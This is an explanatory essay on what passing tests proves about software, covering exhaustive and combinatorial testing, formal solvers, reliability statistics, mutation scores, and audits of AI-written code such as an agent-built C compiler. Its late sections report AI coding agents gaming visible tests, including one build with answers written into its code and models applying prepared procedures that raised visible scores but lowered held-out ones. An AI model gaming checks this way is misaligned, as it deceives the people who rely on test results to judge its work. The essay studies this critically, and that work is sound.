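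The time saved grows quickly with the number of wires. A network with 32 wires has 2<sup>32</sup> zero-one inputs. Testing them all takes 43 seconds at the earlier rate, while testing every ordering of 32 different numbers would take about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> years.

The hypothesis here is that the program only compares and exchanges values at positions fixed in advance, and that each comparator works for every pair of values. An ordinary sorting routine may not satisfy it. For example, a program that counts the zeros in its input and then prints that many zeros, followed by ones, would pass all 65,536 tests and fail on nearly every other list.

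### Machines with a bounded number of states

A program that responds to a series of events of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, even if there are only two kinds of event. *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broștean and Melse, 2024) uses the example of a turnstile that accepts coins and pushes. The turnstile starts locked, a coin unlocks it, and a push lets a visitor through only if it is unlocked. If it locks again after each visitor and a second coin has no further effect, the specification has two states, locked and unlocked.

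The W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow found independently in the 1970s, constructs complete suites for such machines. Each test begins with inputs that should bring the machine to a known state. These are followed by up to *k* + 1 arbitrary inputs, where *k* is the number of states the real machine may have beyond those in the specification. The test ends with inputs that distinguish the specification's states. For the turnstile, this last part can be a single push, because a push gives different results in the two states.

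If the real turnstile has at most two states, three tests make a complete suite, with a reset before each one:

- push, push
- coin, coin, push
- coin, push, push

The hypothesis is that the machine has at most two states, responds the same way every time, and resets properly. If the manufacturer's program instead stores up to two coins as credit, it has a third state for two unused coins. It still passes all three tests, even though a visitor who inserts two coins can let two people through. The test suite that allows for one extra state includes the sequence coin, coin, push, push, which reveals the fault.

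Every extra state doubles the number of tests. The method needs 3 × 2<sup>*k*</sup> tests for the turnstile, after testers drop any test that is only the beginning of a longer test. Vaandrager and colleagues point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, so the test suite grows much faster than the program.

| Extra yes-or-no variables | Most states possible | Extra states (*k*) | Tests |
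|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 192 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 49,152 |
| 4 | 32 | 30 | 3.2 billion |
| 5 | 64 | 62 | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

Testers who cannot see inside a machine rarely have good reason to assume that *k* is small. Chow thought a bound reasonable after enough work on the specification and design, but Vaandrager and colleagues observe that this assumes the tester knows how the machine was built.

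They propose a different hypothesis, that every state of the machine lies within *k* inputs of some common scenario, such as inserting one coin. This allows far more machines, because the number of states can grow exponentially with *k*. They prove that W-method suites are complete for this larger class too. They also give what they call preliminary evidence that the hypothesis is realistic, drawn from models of programs that implement network security protocols. The hypothesis would be false for a turnstile that opens without payment after a secret sequence of twelve coins and pushes, unless *k* were large enough to reach the end of that sequence.

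### Small inputs and combinations of settings

When testers can't justify a hypothesis about structure, they can still test part of the domain completely by running every input up to some size, which is called bounded exhaustive testing. Korat, a tool that Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov described in 2002, does this for data structures in Java programs. A binary tree with up to 12 nodes has 25 links, counting the one to the root, and each can be empty or lead to any of the 12 nodes. This gives about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> arrangements, but most are not trees, and only 208,012 differently shaped trees have exactly 12 nodes.

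To find the valid structures, Korat runs a check that the programmer wrote and records which links the check reads. If the check rejects an arrangement after reading three links, every other arrangement with the same three links must fail too, so Korat skips them. SmallCheck, which Runciman, Naylor and Lindblad published in 2008 for the language Haskell, tests a stated property on all values up to a given depth, starting with the smallest.

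Both tools rely on what the computer scientist Daniel Jackson calls the small scope hypothesis, that most faults show up on some small input. This is often true, because a short list is usually enough to expose a mistake in handling an empty list or a repeated value. But some faults appear only on large inputs. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported one in Java's standard binary search, which looks up a value in a sorted list by repeatedly examining the middle of the remaining range. The code found the middle by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. For lists of about a billion elements or more, the sum could exceed the largest 32-bit integer and become negative. The fault had been in the library for about nine years, and testing every list of up to 12 elements, or even up to a million, could not have found it.

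Combinatorial testing assumes a limit on the number of settings that have to interact for a fault to appear. A program with 34 on-off settings has about 17 billion configurations. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have shown that 33 well-chosen configurations include every combination of values for any three settings, and that 85 do so for any four. So few are enough because each configuration includes one combination of values for each of the 5,984 possible groups of three settings.

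Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo of NIST collected reports of real faults in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) to learn how many settings it takes to trigger a fault in practice. The table gives the percentage of faults that a tester could trigger by choosing the values of at most the given number of settings or inputs.

| Settings or inputs | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
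|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These figures are a good reason to test combinations of three or four settings, but a much weaker reason to conclude that a program has no faults, because the reports cover only faults that somebody noticed. A fault that requires particular values of seven settings, each with ten possible values, appears in only one configuration in ten million, so it may never have been reported. A suite that covers every combination of six settings can miss it. Testing numerical settings also requires assuming that the few values testers choose for each setting represent all the others.

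Neither method guarantees correctness beyond its bound, because the program may contain a branch that goes wrong only on inputs outside that bound. Ruling out such a branch requires examining the code.

### Solvers and model checkers

Software can examine the code too. The fault in Java's binary search came from calculating (*x* + *y*)/2 with 32-bit integers. One repair, for integers that are never negative, uses two operations on binary digits. AND gives 1 where both numbers have a 1, and XOR gives 1 where exactly one of them does:

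> (*x* AND *y*) + (*x* XOR *y*)/2, ignoring any remainder

Checking this formula on all 2<sup>64</sup> pairs of 32-bit numbers would take 5,800 years at the earlier rate, but a bit-vector solver can usually do it in seconds. The solver translates the program and its specification into one logical formula about individual bits. A solution to the formula is an input for which the program gives a wrong answer. For the original calculation with unsigned 32-bit integers, the solver finds a solution such as *x* = *y* = 2<sup>31</sup>, where the sum wraps round to zero. For the repaired version, it reports that no solution exists, so the program is correct for every pair.

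A short argument shows how this is possible without trying the pairs. In each position, the two binary digits add up to twice their AND plus their XOR, which can be checked in all four cases (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1). Since this holds in every position, *x* + *y* always equals twice (*x* AND *y*) plus (*x* XOR *y*), and halving both sides gives the repaired formula.

The solver does not need to find this particular argument. Most bit-vector solvers pass the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that make a logical formula true. The SAT solver chooses values for some variables and works out what follows. If setting one bit to 1 and another to 0 leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a constraint to the formula that excludes this pair of values, which rules out a quarter of all possible assignments at once. When the constraints leave no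 assignment, the solver has proved that there is no solution. Many SAT solvers also write out the steps of this proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check them.

In the worst case, known SAT algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and multiplication is notoriously difficult for them. General SAT solvers can fail to finish when comparing two differently designed multipliers with only a few dozen bits, so Dijkstra's 27-bit circuit might not have been easy for them. Engineers often use special algebraic methods for multipliers instead.

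Model checkers apply similar ideas to systems that run for a long time or do several things at once. Suppose two processes each add 1 to a shared counter by reading its value and then writing back that value plus 1. The four steps can occur in six orders. In two of them, one process finishes before the other starts, and the counter rises by 2. In the other four, both processes read the old value before either writes, so the counter rises by only 1. A thousand test runs may miss one of these orders. A model checker covers all of them by starting from the initial state and following every possible next step until it finds no new states.

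If every state a model checker has reached is acceptable, and every step from those states leads to another of them, no run of any length can reach an unacceptable state. This proof by induction covers infinitely long runs, which no test can complete. It also covers machines whose faults might not appear in any test, because the model checker follows both the correct and the faulty response. A bounded model checker follows only a fixed number of steps, so its guarantee covers only those steps unless it can also show that the program never takes more.

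Solvers and model checkers reason about a description of the program, whereas an exhaustive test runs the program itself. The test therefore also covers the compiler and processor used, while a proof holds only if the description matches what the machine does. For example, a solver that treated integers as unlimited in size would find no error in the faulty calculation in Java's binary search.

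## What a sample of tests shows about the untested inputs

When testers can neither run every input nor justify a hypothesis that covers the untested ones, their tests are only a sample. If every test passes, statistics can put an upper limit on how often the program fails. That limit never reaches zero, so the evidence suits programs whose occasional failure is acceptable.

### The rule of three

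Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction *e* of its inputs, and a tester draws inputs at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − *e*. If the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

> P(all *k* tests pass) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has *e* = 0.0001. The chance that it passes 1,000 random tests is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.905. It would pass 10,000 tests more than a third of the time.

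Testers usually have the opposite problem, since they know that *k* tests passed and want to know how large *e* could be. They can look for the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 5 per cent fluke, by solving (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *k* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, and so

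> *e* ≈ 3/*k*

The rule of three states that if a program passes *k* tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*k* at 95 per cent confidence. Passing a thousand tests puts the rate below about 0.3 per cent, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95 per cent figure describes the method, not the particular program. If a tester ran 1,000 random tests on each of 1,000 programs that fail on 0.3 per cent of inputs, about 50 programs would pass every test, and all 50 would be faulty. For the same reason, the rule does not apply to code selected because it passes those tests.

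### Where the conditions fail

The rule requires inputs drawn from the distribution that the program will receive in use, because the failure rate depends on the users as well as the code. The leap-year rule "divisible by 4 but not by 100" is wrong for one year in 400, so a test of a thousand years drawn uniformly at random from a long range would miss the fault about 8 per cent of the time. A hotel booking system that accepts only dates in the next two years could use the same leap-year rule for centuries without a failure. On a form that asks for the year of birth, it might fail for one customer in 60.

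Engineers call the distribution of inputs in real use the operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that a test generator must produce each case with the same probability as real operation does. Developers of a new product rarely know those probabilities. Tests that a programmer picks by hand may find more faults than random ones, but they are not random draws, so 3/*k* does not bound the failure rate after they pass. The condition also fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. If a program misbehaves on one input in 2<sup>64</sup>, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time.

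The draws must also be independent. Salako and Zhao list several reasons why failures cluster: a control system's inputs change gradually and can linger among the values that make it fail, one failure can corrupt stored data and cause the next, and conditions can get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. Suppose a program fails on 0.3 per cent of runs overall, but a run that follows a failure fails with probability 0.9, so that failures come in bursts averaging ten. In the model Salako and Zhao use, a thousand consecutive runs then all pass with probability 0.74, compared with 0.05 if the runs were independent. The thousand runs therefore provide only about as much evidence as a hundred independent ones.

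Finally, the oracle must detect failures. If it detects only half of the wrong answers, the limit doubles to 6/*k*, and if it never detects a certain kind of failure, no number of tests limits how often that kind occurs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, that does not show that braking was necessary. Testers have to work out what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on a simulation. Salako and Muhammad also show that logs that record failures without distinguishing needless braking from a failure to brake can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

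Doubts of this kind can make good test results lower confidence in a program. In one example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75 per cent confident before testing that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor also suspects that the runs may be correlated, the confidence they can justify rises with the first clean tests but eventually falls as more accumulate. Even a very reliable program is unlikely to pass an extremely long series of tests without failing, but a clean record of that length is likely if the tests were too easy or the oracle missed the failures.

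Confidence does not fall in this way if the program may be free of faults, but it still cannot reach certainty. Suppose the assessor is 70 per cent confident that there are no faults and assigns a 10 per cent probability to the test runs being correlated. By Salako and Zhao's formula, no number of failure-free tests can then guarantee more than about 87.5 per cent confidence.

### One failure in a billion hours

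The rule of three requires a great deal of testing when failures must be extremely rare. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, translate this into a rate of at most about 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate, the rule applies to hours as it does to separate runs, so testers would need about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

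Two papers from 1993 used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish such reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> for a ten-hour flight. If a system only just met it, testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run cleanly for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours will continue to do so. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, they calculated

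> P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After a billion hours without a failure, there is therefore only a 50% chance of another billion without one. The rule of three follows from the same starting assumption, so the figures below differ only because they apply to different claims.

| Claim | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| Even odds of 10<sup>9</sup> more clean hours | 10<sup>9</sup> |
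| 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour | 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 95 per cent chance of 10<sup>9</sup> more clean hours | 1.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> |

Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem, because the remaining faults rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which programmers removed faults one at a time. They estimated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults from one program to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so hours without failure before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program.

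Another idea is to run several separately written versions of a program and let them vote. Experiments found that extra versions helped much less than they would if versions failed independently. With independent failures, two versions that each failed once in 100,000 runs would fail together once in ten billion. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version makes a failure in the other more likely.

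Testing can still establish high reliability for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly, because the rule sets a number of tests rather than a number of hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet their requirement if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system, by contrast, handles ten or more inputs every second. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety software. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support a claim at that limit, and running that many is feasible.

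Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their main message still valid, although cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. For example, a thousand machines that each simulated one demand a second could finish 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> tests in 35 days. They warned that with that many tests, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle matter more than the number of tests. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

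### What prior evidence can add

Airliners fly safely with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that assessors do not start from ignorance. Reviews, analyses and a careful development process give them reason to believe that the software has no critical faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express this belief as a probability *p*. If the software does have a fault, let *q* be its chance of failing on each run. Then

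> P(no failure in *n* runs) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays the same however long the software runs.

Nobody knows *q*, so assessors use conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation takes the worst case consistent with them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that with *p* = 0.95, *n* clean hours make another 10*n* clean hours likely. With the worst value of *q*, the formula gives at least a 96 per cent chance of those further clean hours. For an observer with no prior evidence, the chance would be one in eleven.

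This reduces the testing needed before a system enters service, because the evidence can build up in stages. A new aircraft type may have made only about a thousand test flights. Those flights can support a prediction for the first few months of a small fleet, though not for the type's whole service life. If the small fleet then flies without failures, its record justifies a larger fleet. If each stage multiplies the total number of flights by ten, five stages take it from 1,000 to 100 million. Rushby and colleagues propose this as a model of how certification already works. The people on board during the early stages accept a risk that nobody has yet measured, and if the software changes partway through, it is unclear how much of the old record still applies.

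Nearly all of the 96 per cent comes from the prior belief. With *p* = 0.95, the formula gives at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving any number of runs before any testing. The argument is therefore only as good as the reasons for choosing 0.95. One possible reason is the developers' record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of *n* past projects, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 95 per cent takes 18 successes in a row, where success means that the product met the extreme requirement. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity for software. A team that changes its methods, for instance by letting AI agents write the code, would have to show that its old record is still relevant.

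Prior evidence can thus justify much stronger claims than testing alone, but it has to come from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the profession did not collect figures on how often a supposedly proven property turns out to be false.

### Coverage and mutation scores

Programmers rarely calculate failure rates for ordinary software. They more often measure code coverage, the percentage of a program's statements or branches that run during the tests. This doesn't measure what share of the possible inputs the tests cover. For the faulty average (*x* + *y*)/2 of two unsigned 32-bit integers, a single test on 2 and 4 gives 100 per cent coverage but tries only one of 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs, and the function is wrong for about half of them.

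Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests show almost nothing about code they never run. High coverage shows only that the code ran, and a test can run code without checking the result. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Among suites of the same size, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the number of artificial faults a suite caught.

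Counting artificial faults is the idea behind mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. Here are six mutants of the correct leap-year rule, "(4 divides *y* and 100 does not) or 400 divides *y*":

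| Change | A test that kills the mutant |
|---|---|
| Replace 4 with 5 | 2024 |
| Replace 100 with 200 | 1900 |
| Delete "or 400 divides *y*" | 2000 |
| Replace 4 with 2 | 2022 |
| Replace 400 with 500 | 2400 |
| Replace 100 with 25 | none |

No test can kill the last mutant, because a number divisible by 4 is divisible by 25 exactly when it is divisible by 100. The tests for 2023, 2024 and 1900 run all of the code but kill only two of the other five mutants, a score of 40 per cent. Adding tests for 2000, 2022 and 2400 raises the score to 100 per cent.

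A mutation score can therefore reveal weaknesses that coverage misses, but it measures only how well a suite detects a particular list of changes. The faulty rule "divisible by 4, except 1900" is not on the list, and it still passes all six tests. The tool also mutates the program as written, so it cannot change a clause that the programmer forgot, and a suite can get a perfect score on the wrong function. Inferring correctness from the score requires two hypotheses that DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in 1978: that programmers write nearly correct programs, and that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complicated ones.

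### How often passing code is wrong

Some direct evidence comes from benchmarks and programming contests, which apply fixed test suites to thousands of programs. Auditors can then run more thorough tests on the programs that passed.

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. In an early audit, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced EvalPlus, which generated about 80 times as many tests. The share of tasks that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent, so about one in seven of its solutions that had passed the original tests was wrong. The researchers also found errors in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions.

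Later audits examined SWE-bench, in which an AI system has to fix a reported problem in a real software project and pass the project's tests. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reported that 31 per cent of the passing patches from one GPT-4 agent were suspect because the tests were too weak. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and found 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly marked as successful, enough to change the order of its leaderboards. SWE-Proof, which uses formal verification, found flaws in about a quarter of test-passing patches. The GPT-4 figures describe models now several generations old, but the weak tests were a flaw in the benchmarks.

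*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) examined 20,375 programs that human contestants had submitted to AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, and that had passed every official test. The programs covered 106 problems, with up to 200 programs for each. Five AI agents each wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem, seeing only the problem statement and one correct solution. Together, the agents' tests exposed faults in 906 of the programs, or 4.4 per cent.

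Such a figure is only as reliable as its oracle, so the audit included several checks against false alarms. For each input, eight accepted solutions by different people had to produce a majority answer, and slow but simple programs that try every possibility settled disputes. A separate program, written from the problem statement alone, rejected inputs that broke the stated rules. The results from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, show how much these checks mattered:

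| Step | Submissions left |
|---|---|
| Failed a Codex test but no official test | 746 |
| Remove those that official tests had caught as too slow | 736 |
| Remove failures that did not recur | 729 |
| Remove those where a wider vote of accepted solutions supported the submission | 604 |
| Remove harmless rounding differences | 589 |

Of the 125 submissions that the wider vote cleared, 123 were for a single problem on which the eight reference solutions had been misleading. The audit discarded another 1,094 submissions from the combined list for all five agents that had failed only on inputs the rules forbade. One of the auditors then checked 203 of the findings by hand and overturned none, which puts the share of false alarms below about 2 per cent.

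The count of 906 is a minimum for this sample, since all five agents may have missed other faults. It does not give a rate for the whole site, because the audit took the earliest submissions for each problem, about 9 per cent of those accepted. The official suites caught 93.6 per cent of submissions already known to be wrong, slightly more than any of the agents, and random tests caught 82.7 per cent. Each suite missed faults that another found.

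Xie and colleagues also examined 596 AI-written solutions to 41 recent problems from another contest site, Codeforces. All had passed the site's published sample tests, but further tests showed that at least 63 of them, or 11 per cent, were wrong. On average, a randomly generated input exposed a faulty solution 17.5 per cent of the time. Fifty such inputs exposed only 45 per cent of the faulty solutions, whereas by the formula (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup> they would have exposed practically all of them if each had failed on 17.5 per cent of inputs. The shortfall is partly due to the generator, which produced no usable inputs for some problems, but an average failure rate can also mislead, because random inputs catch some faults at once and others almost never. The 50 inputs chosen by the agent exposed 95 per cent of the faulty solutions.

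The AI solutions also tended to make the same mistakes. For 15 inputs, more of them agreed on one wrong answer than on the right one, so a majority vote among AI programs would have been a faulty oracle. This is the same dependence between versions that Littlewood and Strigini described.

A program can also pass because its tests check only some of what its users need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review in its 2025 *Research Update*. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two mature open-source projects without access to the tests the projects' programmers had written, and it passed those tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. Reviewers examined 15 attempts, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. One of the four had a fault in its core functionality, and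 the others fell short in areas such as documentation, formatting or the agent's own tests. The reviewers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to repair.

Four attempts by an early-2025 model cannot show how often code that passes its tests is unfit for use. The two projects have unusually high standards, and the reviewers were not the maintainers who would have decided whether to accept the code. Still, three of the four rejections were for reasons other than wrong answers on untested inputs, so even a complete set of functional tests would not have prevented them.

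## Code revised until the tests pass

The rule of three assumes that nobody used the tests to choose the program. Hill-climbing breaks this assumption because it discards versions that fail the tests and stops at one that passes. Every successful search ends with all tests passing, so that result is weak evidence about inputs outside the suite.

If 1,024 leap-year functions each have their answer for every year set by a coin toss, on average one will pass tests on ten years. Any function that passes will still be wrong about half the time on other years. If a programmer had instead written a single function before seeing the ten years, passing all ten tests would show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

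A search that uses the results of failed tests needs far fewer attempts. If the suite reports which years failed, at most ten extra lines of the form "if the year is 1900, return 'common'" will make any function pass. A programmer might instead correct the general mistake, which would also fix the results for years outside the suite, but both revisions would get the same score.

### How many tests allow for the selection

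Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule fitted to examples works on new ones, gives the number of tests needed to compensate for selecting a program by its test results. Let *H* be the class of programs that the search could have produced, and |*H*| its size. As before, *e* is a failure rate and the tests are independent random draws from real use. *H* must not depend on which tests are drawn.

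A program with a failure rate above *e* passes *k* tests with a probability below (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is at most exp(−*ek*). There are at most |*H*| such programs, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |*H*| exp(−*ek*). To keep this below a chosen limit *d*, it is enough that

> *k* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*

With that many tests, the chance that the search can return a passing program with a failure rate above *e* is at most *d*. This holds however the search works, even if it can read every test. When *H* contains only one program, ln |*H*| is zero, and for *d* = 0.05 the formula becomes the rule of three, since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.

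A one-megabyte program consists of 8 million bits, so there are 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> possible programs of that size, a number whose natural logarithm is about 5.5 million. For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the bound requires about 5.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> random tests. The table uses *e* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.05.

| Programs the search could have produced | Logarithm of their number | Tests that are enough |
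|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 300 |
| 1,000 programs listed in advance | 6.9 | 990 |
| Any program of 100 bytes | 555 | 56,000 |
| Any program of one megabyte | 5.5 million | 550 million |

The bound is sufficient but not necessary. It protects against the worst possible search, and it counts every string of 8 million bits, although most are gibberish and many of the rest compute the same function. Programmers and AI agents strongly favour sensible programs, so their code often works well after far fewer tests. But anyone who relies on a smaller suite needs some other reason to think that the search found a general solution.

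Limiting what an agent may change reduces the number of tests needed. If developers finish a one-megabyte program before drawing the tests, and the agent then inserts up to 100 bytes in one place, about 57,000 tests are enough.

### Held-out tests

Holding some tests out while revising the code reduces the number needed. Once the code is final, 300 random held-out tests support the same conclusion as 550 million visible ones, because the held-out results played no part in choosing the program.

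*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a careful version of this procedure, in which two AI agents improved a program for processing recordings of Quran recitation. The experimenters split the data once, gave the agents 151 cases to work on, and held back 107. They told both agents that a held-out set existed, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, and scored the final programs themselves. A perfect score on 107 random cases would only put the failure rate below about 3 per cent, but selecting revisions on the other 151 cases would not have inflated that score.

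Held-out tests lose value when developers use the results to revise the code. The loss depends on what the developers learn from the results, and the same bound puts an upper limit on it. Suppose they learn only whether each version passed the whole held-out set, and they stop at the first pass. Every earlier answer was "fail", so the answers could not have influenced which program they wrote next. A hundred versions therefore count as a class of 100 programs in the bound.

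A score, meaning the number of tests passed, gives the developers more information than a pass/fail result. A set of *k* tests has *k* + 1 possible scores, so ten scores could lead the developers to as many as (*k* + 1)<sup>10</sup> different programs.

| What developers learn from the held-out set before the final run | Tests that are enough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 |
| Pass or fail, for up to 100 versions | 760 |
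| The number of tests passed, for ten versions | 9,500 |
| Every input and its expected answer | 550 million, for a one-megabyte program |

These are again worst-case figures, and honest developers may lose much less. A test generator avoids the problem if it can draw new random inputs after each revision.

In experiments, coding agents score much higher on visible tests than on held-out ones. In *SpecBench* (2026), the visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, a visible test might select rows or join two tables, while a held-out test might do both and then group the results. Every model tested could reach the top score on the visible tests for every task, but the gap between visible and held-out scores grew with task complexity.

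*AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents. Eleven builds scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on held-out ones. One had the answers to its two visible cases written into the code. In another part of the experiment, two DeepSeek models sorted tasks by keyword and applied a prepared procedure to each familiar category. This raised their visible scores by 8.1 and 59.4 points but lowered their held-out scores by about 15 points each.

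Selection may not explain all of such a gap, because the hidden cases may also be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026) separates the two effects on one task, designing concrete buildings, by measuring how much the best-known designs also lose on the hidden cases. The agents' designs lost 0.107 more than these did on the benchmark's reward scale (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. The paper also examines failed attempts on the seven tasks where visible scores were the worst guide to hidden ones. In five, the main failure was that the agent had not tested its work on cases like the hidden ones.

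### Claude's C compiler

Anthropic published a much larger example in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without internet access. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. If it translates wrongly, a correct program can misbehave without any warning.

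Each agent worked in a loop of sessions, starting each one with a fresh copy of the shared code and no memory beyond the notes and history stored with the project. It picked a task, usually the most obvious remaining problem, and claimed it by writing a small file so that the other agents would choose something else. It then changed the code and merged the result with the others' work before the next session began. No central agent coordinated the work, although Carlini gave some agents special roles, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation.

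Carlini put most of his effort into the tests because he thought an agent with a faulty verifier would solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts for building open-source software, and added tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he introduced stricter automatic checks on each change. The agents could save time by running a random 1 or 10 per cent of the tests. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so that an agent could recognise anything it had broken.

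The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder to divide among the agents. All 16 met the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. To solve this, Carlini used GCC, a long-established C compiler, as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the agent recompiled some of the randomly selected files with GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. Different agents could then work on different files, although some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair.

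In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, the agents produced a compiler of 100,000 lines of Rust. It could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis and the game *Doom*. It passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a collection of C programs written to expose compiler faults.

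Carlini also listed what it could not do:

- Linux on x86 processors starts in an old 16-bit mode. The compiler's code for this stage was over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so it handed the work to GCC.
- Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. The demonstration used GCC's.
- It built many projects but not all, and was not a drop-in replacement for an established compiler.
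- Even with every optimisation on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off.

He tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He also warned that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

### What the fuzzers found

Outsiders soon tested the compiler by fuzzing, which means running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, in this case programs that the agents had never seen. Csmith and YARPGen, both from John Regehr's research group, generate random C programs. YARPGen also computes what each program should print. Csmith can't, so testers use differential testing, in which they compile each program with two compilers, run both versions, and treat any difference in output as a fault in one of the compilers.

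As Regehr (2026) recounts, a report on the project's GitHub page found that the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. It could still score 99 per cent on the torture tests because those are a different set of programs, and the only set the agents had revised the compiler against.

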